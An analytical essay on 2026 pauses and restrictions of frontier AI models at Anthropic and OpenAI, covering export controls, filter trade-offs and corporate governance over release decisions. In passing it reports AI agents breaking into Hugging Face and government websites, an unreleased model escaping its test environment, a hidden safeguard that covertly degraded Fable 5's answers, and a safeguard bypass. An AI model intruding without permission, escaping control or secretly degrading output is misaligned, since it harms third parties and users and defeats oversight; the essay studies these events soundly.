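On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department stopped the release by using export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't immediately sort its users by nationality, not because the government ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls for such a purpose.

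The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, says the method seems to have amounted to asking the model to fix some code. It quotes Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, as calling this "the model working as intended". The White House, however, considered the bypass very serious but kept its evidence secret.

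Amazon's chief executive took the report to the White House, and executives at other companies also raised the matter with officials. Amazon's role is hard to explain as simple investor pressure because, as Anthropic's shareholder, reseller and competitor, it had financial reasons both to report the problem and to keep quiet.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, after users had been without it for about eighteen days. The lost revenue can only be estimated. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged about $127 million a day. If the two models would have added 10% to that, Anthropic lost about $230 million over the eighteen days, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The true loss was probably smaller because many customers could use Opus instead. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had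 projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter to investors, and its actual revenue was higher.

Fable 5 came back with tighter restrictions. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that the model passed some routine work, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. This inconvenienced the programmers who provide much of Anthropic's revenue, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and then had to buy credits. That limit looks more like a response to scarce chips, since it applied regardless of what people asked.

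Investors and users did not choose this stop and could not prevent it. It applied to only one company, so customers could move to a rival while they waited.

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI slowed its own work that August, saying it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its next model, Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* identifies these as the two developments that showed the risks were growing.

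OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. The Chinese business daily Yicai reported that it then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

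The pause came at a commercially awkward time. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. Because the pause followed a real accident and came when investors wanted faster growth, it is good evidence for a safety motive.

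Sceptics suggested that a company might cite safety as its reason for pausing a training run that was going badly. If OpenAI did this, one would expect it to abandon the run or to get a disappointing model from it, even after fixing the safety problems. Astra's later popularity with customers doesn't rule this out, because the largest run OpenAI paused was for later models.

In early September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra widely, even though the model had reached the critical threshold. It initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Three weeks later, it held back an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent in finishing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The company needed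 to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission.

Persistence is valuable to customers who give agents long jobs. OpenAI also announced the delay on the eve of its annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted great interest. Both facts suggest that the reason for the delay was safety rather than marketing. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time when companies were under pressure to take more responsibility for misuse. A company that expects lawsuits or new rules has a financial reason to be careful, and the delay fits that motive as well as concern for the public.

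### Fewer interruptions or a weaker barrier

When OpenAI announced the wide release of Astra, Anthropic was presenting new versions of Fable and Mythos with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work and slow or stop it.

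An intervention in Fable usually sends the request to an older, weaker model. A nurse who asks about a drug overdose may then get a worse answer because the question resembles one a poisoner might ask. Fewer false alarms help such users. But Anthropic may also have let more harmful requests through, and the 85% figure can't show whether it did because nearly all interventions concern harmless questions.

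Suppose users ask a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous. A filter gives each question a risk score and stops those that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless and dangerous questions each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and dangerous questions score three points higher on average. A threshold that stops 2% of harmless questions would stop about 20,000 of them, along with about 83 of the dangerous ones.

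Anthropic could cut the interruptions to about 3,000 in two ways:

| Filter | Harmless questions stopped | Dangerous questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20,000 | 83 of 100 |
| Same filter with a higher threshold | 3,000 | 60 of 100 |
| Better filter, with averages 3.7 points apart | 3,000 | 83 of 100 |

Both changes reduce interventions by about 85%. The better filter does this without letting through more dangerous requests. The higher threshold spares 17,000 people an interruption but lets through 23 more dangerous requests. If an interruption costs a user $1, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if each extra dangerous request causes less than about $740 of harm on average. Most may cause none, but one that helped someone make a weapon could cause billions of dollars of harm, mostly to people who never use the model.

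Axios links Anthropic's changes to customers' complaints about refusals and to the company's upcoming share sale. At the time, Axios expected Anthropic to publish its prospectus as soon as the following week. Commercial pressure could lead a company to loosen its filter, but so could building a better one. Telling these explanations apart would require running the old and new filters on the same dangerous requests and comparing how many each caught.

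OpenAI was also preparing for a share listing, so a listing doesn't always push a company towards looser safeguards. But OpenAI was at an earlier stage and still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, and it released Astra despite its warning. The difference in tone is weaker evidence than the difference in what the models would do, because a cautious announcement can prepare customers for interruptions and help a company's reputation with regulators.

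Customers had also objected to a rule that let Anthropic store their data for safety monitoring. Anthropic responded with a system that checks prompts and answers on the customer's own computers, which could satisfy these customers and keep the monitoring. The system took longer to provide than a simple exemption. In the meantime, according to Anthropic, some vetted security customers could keep using Mythos 5.2 without the usual 30-day data retention.

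Filters matter more as the models behind them improve. Anthropic reports that without safeguards, Opus 5.5, which it sells to the public, scored higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity tests. On one, which measures how well a model can rediscover known security holes, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Anthropic now relies on filters, rather than on withholding the model, to keep that level of skill from the public.

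### Anthropic's pauses after its share sale

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining was moved from November to January, or later if the company's safety work wasn't ready. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

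Anthropic said it needed time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). No incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. That is only about 2% of its employees, but they come from the teams that build its models and include several senior leaders. Because such people are hard to replace, moving them is stronger evidence of a safety motive than the announcement.

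Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current products stayed on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in November. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that has just taken the lead loses less by waiting than one whose best model is out of date. Commercial pressure may therefore have influenced when Anthropic paused, even if it paused for safety.

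*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and needed its chips for the next stage. A delay could also free chips, which Anthropic had been short of all year, to serve paying customers. If that was the reason, we would expect Anthropic to raise usage limits or rent less of the expensive short-term capacity during the delay. If the reason was safety, we would expect it to wait beyond January if its security wasn't ready, even if a rival had overtaken it.

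The announcement came after Anthropic had sold its shares. In the passage on the delay, Amodei wrote only that the company had decided "recently", so it isn't clear whether it decided before the sale. Anthropic may have expected investors to dislike the news, although its share price rose that day. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* had argued in June that markets reward visible restraint, such as withholding a product, but have no way to reward restraint in training. Anthropic made its restraint in training visible by announcing the delay.

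Publicity is part of Anthropic's stated strategy, so it isn't strong evidence against a safety motive here. Amodei hopes that responsible practices will attract staff and customers, which would push rivals to adopt the same practices. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

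The safety benefit of the delay is also disputed. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Anthropic isn't stopping research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when pretraining begins.

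If the forecasters are right, Anthropic is also giving up much less than six weeks of its technical lead. Its next release could still be delayed by the full six weeks, which would cost it about $780 million in revenue at the $130 million a week used in the earlier example of a delayed release. Even a delay that hardly slows progress could make people safer if it gives Anthropic time to secure the model before anyone can steal it. The forecasters' figure doesn't include this benefit because it measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared the company is for them.

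### Using a model inside the company

A model that the public can't use may still be valuable to its developer. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May. Its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had, on average, between 2021 and 2025. Buntz notes that Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The research organisation METR, which had access to internal data and staff, later estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It thought help from AI was a large part of the reason (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

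Suppose an unreleased model makes its developer's research 20% faster. In the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the developer would have completed almost eleven weeks' worth of work. Investors would have lost some sales but gained nearly two weeks' lead over rivals. They therefore sacrifice less than it appears when a model is withheld, while ordinary users have to wait for any benefit.

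Anthropic has also tried to keep this advantage from others. Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that made its answers worse when someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival frontier model. Researchers found this in the model's documentation within hours, and Ball called it "secret sabotage", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and began telling users when the safeguard affected an answer, but kept the restriction. The company has long argued that careful developers should stay ahead of careless ones, so safety could explain the restriction, but so could a desire simply to protect its lead. Whatever the motive, hiding the safeguard harmed users because they couldn't tell why an answer was poor.

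Use inside a company can endanger people outside it, too. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI's August pause followed the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment. Different kinds of restraint address different dangers:

| Decision | Misuse by customers | Danger from the company's own use | The company's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model from the public | Prevents it | Does little | Leaves it intact |
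| Wait 14 days before using it in capabilities research | Does little | Reduces it for two weeks | Reduces it slightly |
| Delay pretraining | Helps if the company improves its filters meanwhile | Helps if the company improves its security meanwhile | Reduces it slightly if research continues |

If a model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would set the company back by about three days' progress per model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's keeping to the wait as AI progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months, but would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

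Customers and shareholders can easily see whether Anthropic has released a model, but not whether its research teams have waited 14 days before using one. Outside evaluators could check this, because Anthropic has begun to give them roughly the access that employees have.

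## Charters and safety policies: who can stop a release

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of their companies' delays in 2026. Charters, share classes and safety policies determine who else could have forced a delay or prevented one. They are good evidence of who has formal power, but they can't show whether anyone will use it when a delay is expensive.

### The duty to balance interests

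Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

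The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. They could satisfy it by delaying a model to protect hospitals from hackers or by releasing the same model because doctors need it. Section 365 protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

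Under section 365, directors owe users no duty merely because the company affects them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce directors' duty to balance interests, and section 367 requires them to own together at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's IPO price, about 24,000 shares would have been enough, so even a small fund could qualify. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders would need a 2% stake, worth about $17 billion at its spring valuation of $852 billion.

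Users can still sue over other wrongs, such as an injury or a broken contract, as families did with Character.AI. But a novelist who loses a favourite model can't sue the directors for giving users too little weight.

Even shareholders who meet the threshold will find it hard to win. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors generally have to seek the best price, a rule known as *Revlon*. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled on 29 July that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because they must balance price against other interests, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026). His opinion, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026), left open whether courts should still examine such sales more strictly than other decisions. The shareholders' case failed either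 way, because they had not alleged enough to overcome the protection in section 365.

The ruling partly addresses Hart and Zingales's worry about amoral drift, because directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down a higher offer from a bidder who plans to bring back a harmful product. But the law seldom requires such restraint, so they can also accept the offer.

A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, using objectives and standards that its board chooses. It doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish one every year. The latest report covers five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress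 on faith. The report ends with a commentary by the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Those trustees belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. They can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of these seats needs additional approval, so the trustees may be able to fill only three on their own.

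Anthropic has separated voting power from economic ownership by creating five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026; *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*; Anthropic's amended filing).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
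| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

General votes cover most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors whom the trustees don't choose. The trustees and the founders can therefore fill the whole board together. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

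Public shareholders' votes would matter if a majority of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote their Class F share, because the share would then follow the split among Class A votes. The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company. Public shareholders would then control the general votes, but the trustees would keep their seats on the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on.

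The directors chosen by the trustees hold a majority only if the trustees fill all their seats. One seat became vacant in May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned, and was still vacant in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would usually have broken a tie. The vacancy could therefore have allowed management to prevail in a disagreement over a dangerous model.

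The trust itself also had an empty seat in late October. Its four members were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is mainly known for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. These trustees may be good at judging whether executives are being frank, but they would need the company's researchers or outside experts to explain how dangerous a model is.

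Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He says the founders' role could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

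Trustees don't approve ordinary releases. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The pre-sale charter also required Anthropic to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice, loops thinks, was meant to give them time to prevent the step through their directors.

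Until late October, outsiders couldn't check most of this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later with its S-1.

Few outsiders will be able to enforce that agreement. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined voting total for at least a year before suing and throughout the case. That total excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund own only Class N shares, the other shares are worth about $1 trillion at the IPO price, and 10% of them about $100 billion. Nobody who first bought shares in the IPO can qualify before November 2027.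 The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but any of them might be the party breaking it.

### Whether founders and staff can overrule the trustees

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is plausible, but it probably means they can change the trust's rules or abolish it, not that they can reverse its individual decisions.

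The charter in force before the share sale contained no such power. According to loops, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent. The trust agreement has long offered shareholders another route. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a supermajority could amend the agreement without the trustees, as a "failsafe" against trustees who misused their position. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

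The founders hold 50.1% of general votes, which isn't a supermajority, so they would need allies. Employees could be those allies, since their Class E shares carry votes on a few reserved matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The trustees' independence would then depend partly on the self-restraint of the people they are meant to supervise.

Critics once thought outside investors were the greater danger. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the trust agreement was public, warned that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to make up much of a supermajority. That is now much less likely while the two companies hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes.

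Employees might support the trustees in a dispute, because many joined Anthropic for its safety mission. But they also have a lot to lose from a long halt. Their 1.8 billion options were worth about $144 billion more at the IPO price than they would cost to exercise. An employee who leaves for a rival loses the Class E shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This rule keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it also takes the vote away from someone who quits in protest and joins another AI company.

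### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy governs how the company assesses and guards against the dangers of its models. According to Sharma's summary of the steps before a release, the Frontier Red Team tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the company's risk assessment and plans are adequate. They may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work, but Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives leave a release decision to the board.

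The board and the trust must both approve the company's Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' behaviour. Anthropic might argue, for instance, that a model which can find security holes adds little danger because criminals can already use a rival's model for this. Approval matters most in such cases, since a company under commercial pressure would find this argument convenient. But the requirement applies only once someone has decided that the case relies heavily on that argument. Sharma asks who makes sure that executives get the required approvals, and how the company would settle a disagreement among managers, directors and trustees.

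In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing regardless of what its rivals do. It separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it commits the company to regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

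Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also thought that a company couldn't achieve some of the strongest protections without help from governments. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the plan to report more openly but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Other critics had already accused Anthropic of quietly loosening earlier versions of the policy.

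Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious. In the earlier example of a delayed release, waiting alone cost about twenty times as much as waiting with a competitor. But the argument also frees a company from an expensive promise, so it is hard to tell from the revision alone whether Anthropic changed its mind about safety or about what it could afford. Its November 2026 decision to delay pretraining shows that it will sometimes wait without being required to. However, people outside the company could have held it to the old promise, at least in public, whereas executives can shorten a voluntary delay without breaking their word.

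The revision also shows that the original promise did little to bind Anthropic, which wrote the policy and could rewrite it. A customer who had chosen Claude because of the commitment to pause had no say in the change.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity and reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the commercial company and the power to appoint and remove all its directors. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that power. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

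This power is more direct than any Anthropic's trustees have over an ordinary release. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could presumably also sue OpenAI for breaking the agreement. No public official has a comparable agreement with Anthropic about its trust.

The weak point is that many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, considers the memorandum stronger than earlier plans, which would have left the charity mostly giving out grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She adds that outsiders can't judge how well the company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

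OpenAI has taken some steps to address the overlap between its foundation and commercial boards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a director only of the foundation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. The committee therefore has two members who don't answer to shareholders, but they can't outvote the directors who serve on both boards.

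The committee usually gets involved after executives have decided. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. The staff who advise him also work for him, so the committee's power is most useful if it hears about their doubts before the release.

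The 2025 version of the framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

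These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose its filters stop 80% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 20%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 40% and still stop twice as large a share as the rival. It could argue that the overall risk had hardly risen, since determined criminals would use the rival's model anyway. But some people misuse whichever chatbot they already have open, and the weaker filters would stop fewer of their requests.

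Both companies can therefore justify taking less care by pointing to a careless competitor. Anthropic's board and trustees must approve this reasoning when the company relies on it heavily. OpenAI promises to tell the public when it uses this reasoning, so outsiders can object, though perhaps only after the decision.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known test of whether a board can use such powers against the wishes of staff and investors. A charity's board then controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. On 17 November the board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members.

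After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Four days after the dismissal, Altman agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, although they had not lost a vote or a court case.

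The directors' formal power over the chief executive was of little use once the staff were ready to work elsewhere. A charity in control of a company with almost no staff couldn't have done much for its mission. Money was probably not the only reason for the revolt, because staff were also loyal to Altman and angry that the board had explained so little.

However, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, so the episode did not test whether a board could halt a release on safety grounds. Staff who threaten to resign over the loss of their chief executive might well accept a three-month delay to a release, particularly if colleagues on the safety team explain the reasons. The directors also had almost no time to find allies, whereas a committee with written power to halt releases can announce in advance the conditions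 under which it would do so.

OpenAI's later reforms made the power to stop a release more explicit but did not change the leverage of employees, who can still leave, or investors, who can still refuse to provide more money. Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote, and its founders' voting share would make it much harder to remove Dario Amodei without the other founders' support.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

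No outside body chooses most of the directors at the other large American developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through super-voting shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares this arrangement with Anthropic's. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its investors can replace its directors in an ordinary election. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

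All four companies have published policies on severe risks, which their own executives apply. Shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg if he delayed a model for a year, or if he released one against his safety team's advice. Microsoft's directors have more to fear from shareholders who dislike a delay, but Microsoft can also wait longer than a company that sells only AI.

### A request for 90 days

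Sharma recommends that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Suppose Anthropic's safety team asks for such a delay because a new model has twice tried to get around its restrictions during tests, and the sales team objects that it has promised the model to customers.

At the rate used earlier, the delay would cost about $1.7 billion in revenue. About $17 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments would fall due during the delay, but it needs most of that computing for existing customers and research anyway. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, so it could easily afford to wait.

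The delay also carries a less visible financial risk under Anthropic's contracts. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published agreement. If a delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose access to far more than $1.7 billion, at least for a while. Google has no general voting rights at Anthropic, but Anthropic's executives would surely have the target in mind when the two teams made their case.

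The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide first. If they grant the 90 days, the sales team is unlikely to get the decision reversed. A majority of the board could order the release, but shareholders can't replace the board, and a lawsuit would almost certainly fail because section 365 clearly protects an informed decision to run more tests.

If they refuse, the safety team can turn to the board, which can overrule them because it supervises management and can replace the chief executive. Four votes would be enough if all seven seats were filled. The trustees couldn't order the delay themselves, unless the plan relied so heavily on comparisons with rivals that it needed their approval. They could remove directors who ignored the danger and appoint others, but the model might already have been on sale for weeks by the time the new directors had read the evidence.

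At OpenAI, the same request would go through the Safety Advisory Group to Altman. If he refused, the Safety and Security Committee could halt the release, even if the model met every threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The committee wouldn't have to replace anyone first, so it could act within a day. But OpenAI was losing money heavily in mid-2026 and will need more from investors, who can't vote out the committee but can offer less in the next round.

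| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone designated |
| Can impose a delay on the chief executive | The board; the trustees only where their approval is required | The safety committee or the board |
| Chooses the directors | Trustees (four) and founders (three) | The foundation (all) |
| Can sue over the balance of interests | Holders of shares worth $2 million | Holders of 2%, or about $17 billion |
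| Can enforce the special arrangements | Trustees, founders, the company, or holders of 10% for a year | Probably California's attorney general |

Both structures do more to protect a chief executive who wants to delay a release than to protect the public from one who wants to go ahead. At Anthropic, anyone trying to stop a release has to persuade at least four directors to overrule a chief executive they work with every month. OpenAI's committee has clearer authority to intervene, but it depends on the executives it would be overruling for much of its information.

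Users don't always want a delay, either. The software firm might prefer to have the new model now, with a warning about its behaviour, while the hospital with old software might want it held back for longer than 90 days. Neither has a say in the procedure. The sales team represents customers with large contracts and the safety team represents people who might be harmed, but nobody has the job of representing someone who uses the free version to redraft letters.

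### Control by founders

Anthropic created the founders' special share to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders' pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It should do this well, because an activist fund that bought 5% of the company to demand faster releases could not win a vote against united founders.

Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because freedom from shareholders helps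 founders build better companies, or because only founders of very promising companies can get investors to agree to such terms.

Anthropic's founders have also weakened the link between their votes and their wealth. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, and has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Each would keep about $4 billion and the same control, but would lose much less money from a delay. As Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts for managers who own little of a company, this leaves them freer to follow their own aims, whether or not those aims help users.

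Users cannot remove founders who choose badly. Popular AI observes that buying a subscription, or even shares, doesn't change who makes decisions about Claude. The trustees serve humanity's long-term benefit, which can conflict with the wishes of people who use Claude today, such as a nurse who wants fewer interrupted answers about drugs. The trustees could appoint a director with long experience of handling users' complaints, for example at a consumer organisation, but the law doesn't require them to consult users about the choice.

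## Share prices, surveys and testimony: what investors, users and staff want

Few investors, users or employees have a say in a release, but all can react to one. Investors can sell their shares, users can cancel, and staff can resign or speak out. But people may have several reasons for buying a share or leaving a job, and they may tell a pollster they want things they would not give up money for.

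### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November 2026, after it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, as Nolan reported. This goes against the simple view that shareholders punish caution. The shares closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), while the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of shares on the same exchange, rose 1.45%.

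Economists use event studies to estimate how much of such a move came from a piece of news. They take the share's actual return and subtract the return they would have expected without the news:

AR = R − (α + β · Rₘ).

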